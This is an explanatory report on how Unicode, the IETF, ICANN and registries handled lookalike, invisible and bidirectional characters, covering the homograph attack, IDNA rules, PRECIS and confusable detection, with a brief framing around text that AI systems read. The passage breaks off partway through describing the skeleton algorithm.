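# How standards bodies responded to lookalike and invisible characters, and what that suggests for AI input

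## Characters, lookalikes and the bodies that govern them

Almost all modern computers represent written text with Unicode, which gives a number to each letter, digit, punctuation mark and symbol in the world's writing systems. A message typed in Arabic on one machine therefore arrives as Arabic on another. The Unicode Consortium, a non-profit organisation based in California, maintains the system. Version 18.0 of *The Unicode Standard* (2026), published on 16 September, has 172,808 characters. Earlier character sets were small, and most served one language or region. With a universal set, software does not have to guess which set a text uses, but it also has to handle characters that look the same, invisible characters, and characters that change the order in which others appear. People have used all of these to deceive readers, in domain names, in program source code and lately in text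 that AI systems read.

### How software stores and displays text

A character, in the Unicode sense, is an abstract unit of writing, such as the small Latin letter a. Its code point is the number Unicode assigns to it, written in base sixteen after the prefix U+, so the small Latin a is U+0061. Code points run from 0 to 10FFFF in base sixteen, 1,114,112 in all, and most have no character yet. A script is a set of letters that people use together to write one or more languages. English and Vietnamese use the Latin script, and Russian and Bulgarian use the Cyrillic. A glyph is a shape on the screen or on paper, and a font is a collection of glyphs with rules for matching them to characters.

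The Unicode Consortium encodes characters and leaves their shapes, called glyphs, to font makers, so one character can take many shapes. *General Structure*, the chapter that explains the design of the Unicode Standard, gives examples including the lowercase Cyrillic п, which has different italic forms in Russian and Serbian, and Arabic letters whose form depends on their place in the word. Two programs that receive the same text may draw it differently, as long as it remains legible. Nobody can therefore tell from the code points alone whether two characters look the same, because that depends on the font and type size.

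One visible letter can also have several encodings. The é of "café" can be a single character, U+00E9, or a plain e (U+0065) followed by a combining accent (U+0301), which software places over the letter before it. Both are valid. Unicode has both because older standards encoded accented letters differently, and the Consortium wanted text in those encodings to convert accurately. ISO/IEC 8859 treated accented letters as whole characters, while the bibliographic standard ISO 5426 built them from parts. A program that compares the numbers one by one will treat the two spellings of "café" as different, though they look the same to readers.

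Normalization removes this discrepancy by converting equivalent encodings to one agreed form. The procedure in the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) first splits every composite character into its parts until nothing is left to split. It then puts any run of combining marks into a fixed order, so that a q with a dot above and a dot below always has its dots in the same sequence. Two of the four normalization forms, NFD and NFKD, stop there. The other two, NFC and NFKC, then recombine the parts into single characters where these exist. The forms with a K in their names also erase "compatibility" differences, such as the one between the ligature ﬁ, which is a single character, and the two letters f and i.

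| Stored text | NFC | NFD | NFKC | NFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| é as U+00E9 | U+00E9 | U+0065 U+0301 | U+00E9 | U+0065 U+0301 |
| é as U+0065 U+0301 | U+00E9 | U+0065 U+0301 | U+00E9 | U+0065 U+0301 |
| ligature ﬁ, U+FB01 | U+FB01 | U+FB01 | U+0066 U+0069 | U+0066 U+0069 |
| Cyrillic а, U+0430 | U+0430 | U+0430 | U+0430 | U+0430 |

The K forms lose information. For instance, they turn a superscript into an ordinary digit, which ruins a mathematical formula. The Unicode Consortium warns that programs must not apply them blindly to arbitrary text. Its question-and-answer page, *Normalization*, recommends NFC for general text and NFKC for identifiers, such as user names and domain names, which must each refer to one thing. Joining two normalized strings can produce one that is not normalized, so normalization also needs care when a program assembles text from pieces.

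Normalization merges different encodings of the same character, but Cyrillic а and Latin a are different characters, so no normalization form converts one into the other, as the last row of the table shows. The Unicode Consortium also points out that letters with a stroke through them, such as Ø, have no formal decomposition. An O followed by a combining stroke may therefore look the same as Ø but remain distinct after normalization, which gives a forger another way to imitate a name.

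### Where the display and the stored text part

Latin a (U+0061) and Cyrillic а (U+0430) are the standard example of lookalike, or confusable, characters. They look identical in most fonts, so a link that appears to read paypal.com but contains the Cyrillic letter leads to a different site than the reader expects. The Unicode Consortium avoids duplicates within a script: French, German and English writers share one Y. It keeps letters from different scripts separate, partly because many older encodings already did, and Latin o, Cyrillic о and Greek omicron therefore have three code points. Merging characters by shape would also break ordinary operations such as lowercasing. Three different capitals look like a D with a bar, and each has its own small letter (đ, ð and ɖ), so a single merged capital would have no one correct lowercase form. Because all three are Latin, a rule against mixing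 scripts would not catch a swap between them.

Invisible characters cause a different mismatch. The zero width non-joiner (U+200C) keeps software from connecting the letters on either side of it. It has no visible effect inside an English word, so "admin" with a non-joiner after the d looks the same, but a computer counts six characters and treats it as a different name. Correct Persian spelling uses the non-joiner in verbs such as *mi-khāham* ("I want"), where the prefix must keep its word-final letter shape while staying close to the stem. Its counterpart, the zero width joiner (U+200D), is needed to write the name of Sri Lanka in Sinhala. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) FAQ*, Unicode's designers at first meant both joiners to affect only presentation, but some spellings later came to differ in meaning depending on whether they included one.

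Emoji rely on invisible characters too. A joiner combines the emoji for a man, a woman and a child into one picture of a family. A variation selector specifies a particular shape for the character before it, such as the coloured version of a symbol. The flags of England, Scotland and Wales consist of a black flag followed by tag characters, a block of invisible characters that mirrors ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation. Many of these characters have a property called default ignorable, which means that software that does not support them should display nothing in their place. The Consortium has set aside 4,096 code points in one region of the code space for characters with this property, including the tag characters and most of the variation selectors. The property prevents older phones from showing a row of empty boxes after an emoji, but it also lets a long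 run of such characters pass through a program without appearing on screen.

The third mismatch is between the order in which text is stored and the order in which it is displayed. Software stores text in logical order, roughly the order in which a person types it, and the Unicode Bidirectional Algorithm determines the display order from each character's built-in direction. Arabic and Hebrew letters run from right to left while their numbers usually run from left to right, so even a purely Arabic sentence with a date in it involves both directions. When text mixes languages, the built-in directions are not always enough. For example, an Arabic sentence that mentions the programming language C++ may show the plus signs on the wrong side of the C. Unicode therefore includes bidirectional controls, invisible characters that writers can use to correct the order.

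Anyone can use the same controls to mislead. The right-to-left override (U+202E) makes the characters after it display from right to left. A file name made up of "invoice", the override and "fdp.exe" appears as "invoiceexe.pdf", so a user who opens what looks like a document starts a program. Reordering can also confuse readers without any control character. In the Unicode Consortium's example, a domain name stored as "B1.2d", where B stands for an Arabic or Hebrew letter, appears as "1.2dB" in a right-to-left paragraph, so part of the name seems to have moved across the dot.

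A general ban on these characters would therefore harm people who use them honestly. Russian writers would lose their alphabet, Persian writers would lose their spelling, and Arabic writers could no longer quote English legibly. The Consortium has promised never to remove a character once it has assigned one, so it can only discourage its use. Restrictions are easier to justify for identifiers, which have never been able to represent everything people write. English speakers manage without apostrophes in domain names, even though "can't" and "cant" become identical there.

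The Unicode Consortium's rules for text in general allow a program to support only some characters and to transform text knowingly. They forbid it to delete characters that it does not understand from text that it presents as unmodified. A developer can therefore strip invisible characters and still conform to the standard, provided that the program does not present the result as unmodified.

### Who decides what

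The Unicode Consortium decides which characters exist and publishes more than a hundred properties for them, including a character's script, its direction and whether software may ignore it. Its Unicode Technical Committee (UTC), a small body in which large software companies hold most of the votes, makes these decisions. The Unicode Consortium's *Draft Minutes of UTC Meeting 188* (2026) list eight full members in good standing: Adobe, Airbnb, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Translated. They also list four supporting members, among them Stanford and the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. The minutes give the voting membership in regular attendance as 4.5, so a quorum was 2.25.

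The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), founded in 1986, writes the protocols that computers use to communicate on the internet. Unlike the Consortium, it has no membership, anyone may join a working group's mailing list, and groups decide by "rough consensus" instead of by vote. Its IDNA rules specify which non-ASCII characters a domain name may contain and use an encoding called Punycode to convert such names to ASCII for the domain name system.

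Other bodies decide whether a particular person may register a particular name. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, requires the 2008 version of IDNA in the root zone, the top of the system's hierarchy, and in every top-level domain under contract with it. The registries, which each run a top-level domain such as .com or .de, add their own policies, which can differ even between neighbouring countries that share a language. For example, the German registry accepts names containing ß, but the Austrian registry does not. By 2020 people had registered more than eight million names with non-ASCII characters, most of them in Chinese, Latin or Cyrillic script. Browser vendors choose whether the address bar shows such a name in its own script or as Punycode.

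The false paypal.com contains a Cyrillic а, which the Unicode Consortium encoded because Russian needs it. The IETF's rules permit it in domain names because it is an ordinary letter. The .com registry can refuse a name that mixes Cyrillic and Latin letters, or sell it. If it sells the name, the user's protection depends on the browser. None of these bodies answers to another, except that registries with ICANN contracts answer to ICANN. However, Apple, Google and Microsoft make browsers and also vote in the Consortium's technical committee.

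### What the documents require

The Consortium publishes three kinds of report, and only one is binding on products that conform to the Unicode Standard. Unicode Standard Annexes, which include those on normalization and the Bidirectional Algorithm, are part of the standard, so a conforming product must follow them. A Unicode Technical Standard is an independent specification that developers may adopt or ignore. A Unicode Technical Report contains only information and advice. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Preface* to the standard, Unicode Technical Standard #39, which covers detecting confusable characters, is not part of the standard. A company can therefore truthfully claim full conformance to Unicode without doing anything about lookalikes.

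The IETF's documents are called RFCs, short for "Request for Comments", and some people wrongly assume that every RFC is a standard. The IETF's *Not All RFCs are Standards* (1995) called it "a regrettably well spread misconception" that publication confers some recognition. Some RFCs are informational or experimental. Those meant as standards begin as a Proposed Standard, and many never go further. The final stage, Internet Standard, requires evidence that the technology works across products and is in wide use. A separate series, Best Current Practice, records recommendations and the IETF's own procedures.

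Even a full standard binds only those who choose to follow it. *IETF Mission Statement* (Alvestrand, 2004) defines a standard as an agreed description of how to do a thing, with no attempt "to police its usage". The IETF still calls its standards voluntary and says that it does not control the internet, "or even patrol" it. The Unicode Consortium takes much the same position. It publishes test data, and a program that claims to normalize text must reproduce the results in that data. But according to its *Unicode Conformance Model* (2025), the Consortium has neither required nor approved any test by which an outsider would verify a product. Enforcement has to come from a contract, as with ICANN and the registries, from customers, or from another specification that requires conformance to the standard.

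### The homograph attack

In February 2002, before the IETF had finished its first rules for non-ASCII domain names, Gabrilovich and Gontmakher, two doctoral students at the Technion in Israel, published *The Homograph Attack*. It described how a forger could replace letters in a well-known domain name with identical-looking letters from another alphabet. Its opening example was a fraud that had not used this trick. On 7 April 2000, an anonymous web page in the style of the Bloomberg news service reported that PairGain Technologies was about to be bought for about twice its market value. The link to the page, posted on a Yahoo message board, showed only a numerical address, but many readers believed the story, and the share price rose 31% before collapsing. Gabrilovich and Gontmakher argued that by using Russian letters in place of the o or the e, the forger could have had an address that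 read bloomberg.com, and even a careful reader would not have noticed the difference.

In their second, worse scenario, an attacker registers a lookalike of a bank's domain and sets up a server there to forward all traffic to the real bank while recording passwords. He then breaks into popular websites that link to the bank and changes the links. Customers see the genuine pages and can bank as usual, and those who bookmark the false address may go on using it for years. The scheme works because people usually click on addresses rather than type them.

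To show that registration was possible, Gabrilovich and Gontmakher registered a copy of microsoft.com with a Russian с and о. At the time, most browsers needed extra software to reach such a name, and some displayed it as a garbled ASCII string. The Unicode mailing list had recently been discussing the same problem, and Beebe (2002), in *Unicode and Security*, a message to the list that same month, pointed to the article as a printed account of it. The Unicode Consortium now states that the vast majority of deceptive addresses resemble "security-wellsfargo.com" and contain no unusual characters, so even a perfect defence against lookalikes would stop only a small part of online fraud.

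Gabrilovich and Gontmakher also proposed remedies, and saw a drawback in each. A ban on names that mix alphabets would be simplest, but they feared it would block useful ones such as CNNenEspañol.com. Unicode classes ñ as a Latin letter, however, so that name doesn't mix alphabets. The Unicode Consortium gives a better example in SONY日本.com, which legitimately mixes Latin and Japanese. A ban on mixing also would not catch a name spelled wholly in one foreign script, such as the Cyrillic imitation of apple.com that a researcher registered in 2017. The browser could instead colour every international letter in an address, which they thought many users would find intrusive, or mark only names that mix alphabets within a word. Their last suggestion was that the browser use a map of identical letters to look for registered names that resemble the one requested, and warn the user of possible fraud.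 They did not explain how a browser would determine which names were registered.

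## Deciding which characters a domain name may contain

When Gabrilovich and Gontmakher registered their copy of microsoft.com, the IETF had not yet agreed how a domain name could contain a Russian letter. The domain name system (DNS), the distributed database that turns names into network addresses, worked with English letters, digits and the hyphen. Klensin, Faltstrom and Karp (2006) explained in *Review and Recommendations for Internationalized Domain Names (IDNs)* that a DNS lookup returns either the record for the exact string requested or an error. All servers must also compare names in the same way, because any of them may store and reuse another's answers, so new matching rules would have meant changing every server. The IETF left the DNS as it was and had browsers, mail programs and other applications handle the new characters, an approach it named Internationalizing Domain Names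 in Applications (IDNA).

### From bücher.de to an ASCII name

A label is one of the parts of a domain name separated by dots, such as "bücher" in bücher.de. *Unicode IDNA Compatibility Processing* (Davis, Suignard and Scherer, 2024), a draft revision of the Unicode Consortium's specification for domain names with non-ASCII characters, describes three steps for preparing a label for the DNS. If a user types Bücher.de, the browser first maps the label to a standard form, which turns B into b and would also merge a u and a combining diaeresis into the single character ü. It then checks that every character in the result is allowed in a domain name. Finally, it encodes the label in ASCII with Punycode and looks up xn--bcher-kva.de in the DNS.

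Punycode encodes "bücher" by copying its ASCII letters, "bcher", adding a hyphen, and then writing a single number that records both the missing letter and its position. A letter could be inserted in six places in "bcher". The encoder counts through all six for code point 128, the first after ASCII, then all six for 129, and so on until it reaches ü, code point 252, in the second place. That takes (252 − 128) × 6 + 1 = 745 steps. Punycode writes 745 as "kva", using the letters a to z for 0 to 25 and the digits 0 to 9 for 26 to 35, with the smallest part first. Here k stands for 10, v for 21 × 35, and the final a, worth zero, marks the end of the number: 10 + 21 × 35 = 745. The prefix xn-- marks the whole label as encoded.

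The process is reversible, so the browser can turn the ASCII name back into bücher.de for display. It shows the mapped form, which has a small security benefit because a link to googIe.com, with a capital I in place of the l, appears as googie.com.

Punycode can encode any sequence of Unicode characters, including invisible ones, so it offers no protection by itself. Protection depends on checking the characters before they are encoded, and the IETF has written the rules for that check twice.

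### The 2003 rules and their review

The first rules, IDNA2003, are set out in RFC 3454 and RFCs 3490 to 3492. They rely on stringprep, a general set of tables and operations for converting Unicode strings to a standard form. Each protocol that used stringprep had to choose which tables and operations to apply, and the selection for domain names was called Nameprep. Nameprep converted capitals to lowercase, applied the normalization form NFKC, deleted some invisible characters, and rejected anything on a list of prohibited characters. All other characters were allowed, so √.com was valid.

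IDNA2003's tables covered Unicode 3.2, the current version when the IETF wrote them. Browsers could look up domain names containing characters added to Unicode later, but registries could not register them, which excluded letters that some modern languages need. The IETF had no established way to move to a newer version of Unicode and would have had to make a new selection of characters for each one.

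Registries under contract with ICANN already had to prohibit every code point they had not explicitly permitted, under guidelines that ICANN first issued soon after IDNA2003. The guidelines also required registries to associate each name with a language, but let each registry decide which letters a language had. The results differed so much that many people saw a crisis. The second version, which ICANN's board endorsed in November 2005, allowed policies based on script. All the characters in a label had to come from one script, except in languages whose normal spelling mixes several, as Japanese does.

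In their review for the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), the committee that gives the IETF architectural advice, Klensin and colleagues recommended removing characters that do not belong to the writing of any language, removing punctuation that separates words, and finding a way to follow new versions of Unicode. The IAB also concluded that the wider community agreed on listing permitted characters instead of "excluding a small number of characters from the total Unicode set". A list of exclusions lets through any character its compilers overlooked, as well as any that Unicode adds later. An oversight in a list of permitted characters prevents someone from registering a name they want, which is easier to fix than a name that a forger already owns.

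### How IDNA2008 computes a status

The IETF published the replacement, IDNA2008, as RFC 5890 to 5894 in August 2010. In *The Unicode Code Points and Internationalized Domain Names for Applications (IDNA)*, Faltstrom (2010) gave a procedure that computes the status of any code point from properties published by the Unicode Consortium, rather than a master list of permitted characters. A code point can be valid, disallowed, unassigned, or valid only in a certain context. The procedure applies a series of tests, and the first one that a code point meets determines its status.

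| Test, in order | Status | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| On a list of 41 exceptions | As listed | ß is valid |
| On a list for backward compatibility | As listed | None: the list was empty in 2010 |
| No character assigned | Unassigned | |
| a to z, 0 to 9 or hyphen | Valid | b |
| Zero width joiner or non-joiner | Depends on context | U+200C, U+200D |
| Changes under NFKC and case folding | Disallowed | B, the ligature ﬁ |
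| Default ignorable, white space, or permanently reserved as a non-character | Disallowed | Tag characters, variation selectors, right-to-left override |
| In one of three blocks of musical notation and combining marks for symbols | Disallowed | |
| Component of an old Korean syllable | Disallowed | |
| Letter, combining mark or decimal digit | Valid | ü, Cyrillic а |
| Anything else | Disallowed | √, ♥, ? |

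The order of the tests matters. Case folding turns ß into ss, so the sixth test would disallow ß if the exceptions did not come first. The two joiners are default ignorable, so the seventh test would disallow them if the fifth did not apply first. The seventh test does disallow tag characters and variation selectors, so nobody had to list them. The Cyrillic а, however, passes for the same reason that ü does, so the procedure does not block the false paypal.com. Davis and colleagues state that neither IDNA2008 nor their own specification addresses that problem.

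A few visible characters also have rules about context. The middle dot is valid only between two l's, where Catalan spelling uses it. ICANN's training slides *How It Works Internationalized Domain Names* (2026) give "l·l" as an example. Arabic has two sets of digits, and a label may not mix them. Registries must enforce these rules, but browsers need not check them when they look up a name.

For Unicode 12.0, the procedure makes 123,006 code points valid and disallows 154,542. When the Consortium adds a letter, any program with the new data can compute its status without waiting for an RFC. Klensin and Fältström (spelled Faltstrom in older RFCs) recalled in *Internationalized Domain Names for Applications (IDNA) Review for New Unicode Versions* (2020) that the IETF had several reasons for the change, and that IDNA2003's dependence on fixed tables was not the main one. The change also helped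 customers, because IDNA2003 had left it unclear whether they were registering Bücher.de or bücher.de, and only bücher.de is valid under IDNA2008.

IDNA2008's shorter list of allowed characters improved security very little. It dropped about eight thousand characters, including all capitals and 3,254 symbols and punctuation marks. According to Google data cited by the Unicode Consortium, removing the symbols and punctuation cut the opportunities for spoofing by about 0.000016%, weighted by frequency. In another Google study, of a billion web pages, the 277 most common confusable addresses all used letters or digits. Predictability and easier maintenance are therefore much stronger reasons for IDNA2008 than any reduction in fraud.

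The IETF also expects every registry to allow only a subset of the valid characters, limited to those it understands. Klensin and Freytag (2024) restated this in *Internationalized Domain Names in Applications (IDNA)*, a draft on registries' duties. Klensin and Fältström conceded that reliance on registries "has often not worked out well in the past".

### The joiners

IDNA2003 deleted the zero width joiner and non-joiner in its mapping step. This kept forgers from using them, but it also merged words that Persian readers tell apart. The Persian for "a letter" (a piece of mail) and "names of" can be spelled with the same letters in the same order, differing only by a non-joiner in "a letter" that keeps the h in its word-final shape. *Unicode IDNA Compatibility Processing* (Davis and Suignard, 2023, an earlier draft) shows that both spellings led to xn--mgba3gch31f.com under IDNA2003, while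 under IDNA2008 the spelling with the non-joiner has its own name, xn--mgba3gch31f060k.com.

IDNA2008 therefore had to define where joiners and non-joiners are allowed. In April 2008 Alireza Saleh of nic.ir, Iran's registry, wrote to the IETF's mailing list that he could not find the rule for Arabic script. Klensin (2008) replied in *ZWNJ and CONTEXT* that the group was considering two options, one for Indic scripts only and one that included some other scripts as well. The IETF chose the broader one. A non-joiner may follow a virama, the sign in Indic scripts that cancels a consonant's built-in vowel, or separate two letters that would otherwise connect, as in the Persian example. A joiner may only follow a virama. Neither character is allowed in "admin", because Latin script has no virama and its letters do not connect in this sense.

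Josefsson (2012), in *confusing notation in the ZERO WIDTH NON-JOINER contextual rule*, complained that the rule's text was underspecified and that implementations already differed. The IETF clarified in the standard in 2020 that the rule must hold separately for each non-joiner in the label. Sources also disagree about who has to check. Faltstrom's text does not allow applications even to look up a name that breaks the rule, but Davis and colleagues write that applications need not check at lookup and that security therefore depends on registries. The IETF wrote the rule and its text is explicit, but a developer who relied on the Consortium's account would leave the check out.

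The Unicode Consortium set stricter conditions than the IETF in its annex on identifiers. It required a letter before the virama and, for the non-joiner, another letter after it, and it did not allow a joiner before a dependent vowel sign. The IETF's rule lets a non-joiner end a label after a virama, where it may be invisible to the reader. Even in the right places, a joiner does not always change what the reader sees, and Davis and colleagues judge that IDNA2008's conditions miss most of the cases where joiners make two different names look alike.

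In Unicode 15.0, the Consortium removed both characters from the set allowed in identifiers by default, so a system that needs them now has to add them deliberately. ICANN has also become stricter. It bars the joiner from the root zone, and its model rules for Sinhala names below the top level permit it only in a few dozen listed combinations. General rules about context proved too loose for invisible characters, and the bodies that wanted more safety went back to lists.

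### An Arabic letter with two encodings

Unicode 7.0, published in 2014, added U+08A1, the Arabic letter beh with a hamza above it. Writers could already produce the same shape by typing an ordinary beh (U+0628) and then a combining hamza (U+0654). Normalization merges the two encodings of é, so they do no harm. But the Unicode Consortium did not declare the two forms of this Arabic letter equivalent, so no normalization form merges them. Two people could therefore register names that look the same even in a large, clear font. A ban on mixing scripts would not prevent this, since both forms are Arabic.

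The IETF had appointed Fältström as the expert supervising its published tables of IDNA statuses, which are maintained by IANA, the internet's registry of protocol parameters. In July 2014, after Klensin raised the issue, Fältström reacted by "pulling the hand brake", as he later recalled in the mailing-list thread *Expiration impending* (Fältström, 2018). That same month, Klensin and Faltstrom (2014) published a draft that proposed disallowing the letter.

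On 27 January, the IAB (2015) went further and recommended that IANA not update its tables to Unicode 7.0 until the IETF had agreed on a solution. It also recommended that nobody use a hamza above another letter in new identifiers that carry no language information. The advice covered nine letters and any character followed by the combining hamza. The IAB had found the problem in only three letters and acknowledged that the advice was "wider than strictly needed".

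Roozbeh Pournader objected that the advice was almost impossible to follow because the list included the yeh with hamza, perhaps one of the ten most frequent letters in Arabic script. Sullivan (2015) quoted him in *IAB Statement on Identifiers and Unicode 7.0.0* and asked which of the IAB's statements were wrong.

Mark Davis, a founder of the Unicode Consortium, disputed the premise in the same discussion. Davis (2015) wrote that Unicode does not consider the two forms to be one character, just as it does not merge Latin o with Cyrillic о, or ø with an o followed by a combining stroke. He also warned that changing normalization now would cause severe compatibility problems. Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet's basic protocols, replied that the important thing in IDNA2008 was for each name to have a single representation after normalization, and that no normalization gave an unambiguous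 result here (Cerf, 2015). If Davis was right, U+08A1 was one more lookalike for registries to manage, whereas Cerf's argument implied that IDNA2008 rested on a false assumption.

The IAB revised its statement on 11 February, keeping mainly the request that the IETF resolve the matter, which the IETF did not do. By October 2017, Klensin was describing it in a later version of the draft as a much more general problem with Unicode normalization. A survey mentioned in *Expiration impending* found that a small but significant number of older code points behaved the same way.

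The IAB (2018) then reported that three attempts had produced no consensus. It judged that the freeze was causing continuing damage because software was already computing statuses from newer versions of Unicode, and it asked for up-to-date tables by June. In *Internationalized Domain Names for Applications 2008 (IDNA2008) and Unicode 12.0.0* (2022), Fältström recorded that U+08A1 is valid without any exception, as ø is, and that the underlying problem with combining sequences is still not fully understood. Davis's view therefore prevailed on the practical question, but Cerf's objection on the general question is still unanswered.

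The dispute led the IETF to clarify how it reviews new versions of Unicode. Klensin and Fältström's 2020 document separates a mechanical comparison, which shows whether any existing character has changed status, from a study of the new characters, which needs a team because no single expert knows enough scripts. The team can mark a doubtful character "under review", which means that people should treat it as unsafe for the time being. The document also restored an earlier promise that a valid name should stay valid unless there is extremely strong evidence of harm. In previous reviews, the IETF had let statuses change whenever Unicode's properties changed.

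No review under these rules has been published. The last complete review covers Unicode 12.0, six major versions behind the current 18.0. The IETF draft for version 15, *Internationalized Domain Names for Applications 2008 (IDNA2008) and Unicode 15.0.0*, expired. Its successor, *Internationalized Domain Names for Applications 2008 (IDNA2008) and Unicode 17.0.0* (Fältström, 2025), would have put certain characters under review, but it expired in September 2025.

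Domain names still work with newer characters, because IANA's tables are only a convenience and each program may compute statuses for itself. The Unicode Consortium also publishes the computed results for each version. But experts no longer study new characters the way they did when they found U+08A1. Very few people do this work. According to the IETF's *Unicode liaison relationship* page, Fältström is both the contact with the Consortium and the maintainer of the software that generates the tables.

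### Why browsers follow a different specification

IDNA2008 created a problem for browser vendors because it has no mapping step of its own. Capital letters are invalid, and each program may convert them as it likes before applying the standard. In the Unicode Consortium's example, TÜRKIYE.com, one browser may turn the I into i while another, following Turkish convention, turns it into the dotless ı, so the same link can lead to two different sites.

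The other problem was that IDNA2008 handles ß, the Greek final sigma ς and the two joiners differently from IDNA2003. A link to faß.de used to lead to fass.de and now leads to xn--fa-hia.de. Davis and colleagues describe how a thief could exploit this. Alice banks at sparkasse-gießen.de, and her older browser takes her to the genuine site, sparkasse-giessen.de. Then she checks her account on a friend's newer browser, which keeps the ß and opens a site the thief has registered.

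The Consortium responded with Unicode Technical Standard #46, edited by Davis and colleagues. It defines one mapping for everybody, and it originally offered "transitional processing", which treated the four characters as IDNA2003 had. It also continued to accept symbols, so √.com still worked. Browser vendors had good reason to adopt it, because existing web pages contained links written under the old rules and users expected to be able to type capitals or, in Chinese and Japanese, the ideographic full stop. A browser that tried IDNA2008 first and IDNA2003 second would have had to maintain two sets of tables and sometimes look a name up twice. Anyone who hands out names below their own domain, as blogspot.com did, is in effect a registry, so there are millions of registries and they could not all have switched on the same day.

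The IETF was unhappy with this. Fältström complained in 2022 that the standard has several profiles, so two programs that both claim to conform to it may not behave the same way, let alone match IDNA2008. He also pointed out that it relies on a binding table much like the one in stringprep, which the IETF had abandoned.

The gap has since narrowed. Davis and Suignard's 2023 draft deprecated transitional processing and reported that all major implementations had stopped using it for the four characters. Browsers now keep the ß in faß.de, as IDNA2008 requires. Protection against the Gießen fraud now falls to registries, which can require both spellings to have the same owner (bundling) or refuse to register the second (blocking). ICANN's Latin rules for the root zone prescribe bundling for ß and ss.

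The two standards still differ on symbols, although Davis and colleagues expect this difference to disappear as registries refuse names that contain them. A draft submitted to the IETF in 2026 proposed that services which look up names for other programs accept Unicode and convert it by the Consortium's standard, without transitional processing. It cites existing practice on several major platforms. If the IETF adopted the draft, the Consortium's standard would become the IETF's rule for conversion.

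### Rules for other strings

*Internationalized Domain Names in Applications (IDNA)* (Klensin, 2010) covers only domain names, "not free text". Other protocols had to compare user names and passwords, and many of them had used stringprep. RFC 8264, *PRECIS Framework* (Saint-Andre and Blanchet, 2017), defines stringprep's successor. PRECIS stands for the preparation, enforcement and comparison of internationalized strings. Like IDNA2008, it computes each character's status from Unicode properties, but it defines two classes of string. The identifier class, suited to user names, consists mainly of letters and digits, plus all visible ASCII characters. The freeform class adds spaces, symbols and punctuation, and suits passwords and nicknames. Each protocol chooses a class and specifies details such as whether capitals matter.

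Both classes exclude default ignorable characters, apart from the two joiners in approved contexts, so tag characters and variation selectors cannot appear even in a freeform string. This prevents people from hiding text in those characters, but it also rules out some ordinary emoji. A heart with the selector that makes it red is not a valid nickname, and neither is a family emoji, because its joiners do not follow a virama.

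The IETF's most recent rules are far more permissive. In August 2025 Bray and Hoffman published RFC 9839, *Unicode Character Repertoire Subsets*, which advises designers of protocols and data formats with text fields. It focuses on code points that cause trouble in almost any text. Surrogates exist only to help one encoding, UTF-16, represent large code points, and they mean nothing by themselves. Noncharacters are code points that the Consortium has promised never to assign. Old control codes, such as the one that rang a terminal's bell, are rarely useful in modern data.

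| Subset in RFC 9839 | Surrogates | Old control codes | Noncharacters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicode Scalars | Excluded | Allowed | Allowed |
| XML Characters | Excluded | Partly excluded | Two excluded |
| Unicode Assignables | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

All three subsets allow tabs and line breaks. Bray and Hoffman leave the choice of subset to the designer, and they warn against silently deleting a bad code point, which is a known security risk. A program should report an error or replace the code point with U+FFFD, the replacement character.

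Unicode Assignables, the strictest subset in RFC 9839, contains every joiner, variation selector, tag character and bidirectional control. A text field that fully complies with RFC 9839 can therefore contain a whole sentence in tag characters, which PRECIS does not allow in nicknames.

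## Detecting confusable strings

The rules in IDNA2008 and PRECIS mostly apply to characters one at a time, and both accept the Cyrillic а in the fake paypal.com. To catch the fake, a program has to compare the whole name with the one it imitates. Gabrilovich and Gontmakher had suggested a map of letters that look identical for this purpose, and the Unicode Consortium published one in August 2006 with the first version of Unicode Technical Standard #39. The current version, *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), is dated 27 August and is part of Unicode 18.0. It contains a list of characters suitable for identifiers, a test of whether two strings look alike, and a scale of how freely a string mixes scripts.

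### Which characters an identifier may use

The Consortium assigns every code point an Identifier_Status of Allowed or Restricted, and at least one Identifier_Type, which gives the reason for that status. Any code point missing from the published list of Allowed characters is Restricted.

| Identifier_Type | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | Allowed | Characters of scripts in widespread everyday use, such as ü and Cyrillic а |
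| Inclusion | Allowed | Exceptions that some languages need, such as the Catalan middle dot |
| Limited_Use | Restricted | Scripts with limited modern use, such as Balinese |
| Exclusion | Restricted | Historic scripts and some with very little modern use, such as Buginese |
| Obsolete, Uncommon_Use, Technical | Restricted | Outdated, rare or specialised characters, even in common scripts |
| Not_XID | Restricted | Characters that Unicode's default rules for identifiers leave out, such as ♥ |
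| Not_NFKC | Restricted | Characters that NFKC replaces, such as the ligature ﬁ |
| Default_Ignorable | Restricted | Tag characters, variation selectors and the two joiners |
| Deprecated | Restricted | Characters that the Consortium advises people not to use |
| Not_Character | Restricted | Unassigned and private-use code points and most control codes |

Few systems adopt the Allowed set as it stands. The Consortium expects them to use it as a filter on the characters they already accept:

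C′ = (C ∩ Allowed) ∪ Exception

Here C is the set of characters a system currently allows in identifiers, and C′ is the safer set that replaces it. For example, a programming language might accept the letters of every script, the digits and the dollar sign. Intersecting C with the Allowed set removes the Balinese letters but also the dollar sign, which is neither a letter nor a digit. The language's designers need the dollar sign, so they add it back as an exception. A system can refuse new names that contain characters outside C′, let people appeal, or only warn users who look up such names.

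The filter disadvantages users of smaller scripts. In 2025 PANDI, the registry for Indonesia's .id domain, asked the Consortium to reclassify Balinese and Buginese. The working group on character properties declined both requests in January 2026, and Scherer and Hadley (2026) gave its reasons in *UTC #186 properties feedback & recommendations*. Several million people speak Buginese, and PANDI had documented the script on signs and in teaching materials. However, the only website it found with running text in the script was a small one whose dated pages all came from three days in June 2025. PANDI thought the classification was hindering adoption, but the group replied that everyday use has to come first.

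The group is right that the classification does not affect text in general, but a service that applies the profile unchanged will refuse a Buginese user name, which is also an everyday use of the script. There is a practical reason for caution about admitting limited-use scripts, too. The Consortium has not made them a priority in its search for lookalikes, so its comparison data is less helpful to services that admit them.

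### The skeleton algorithm

That data is in a file called confusables.txt. It maps a character to its prototype, one or more characters that represent everything of the same shape. Cyrillic с (U+0441) and Coptic ⲥ (U+2CA5) both have the Latin c as their prototype. The prototype of both the digit 1 and the capital I is the lowercase l, and the prototype of the ligature œ is o followed by e. A character not in the file is its own prototype.

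To compare two strings, a program computes a skeleton for each in four steps:

1. Convert the string to NFD, the normalization form that splits accented letters.
2. Remove every default ignorable character.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype.
4. Convert the result to NFD again.

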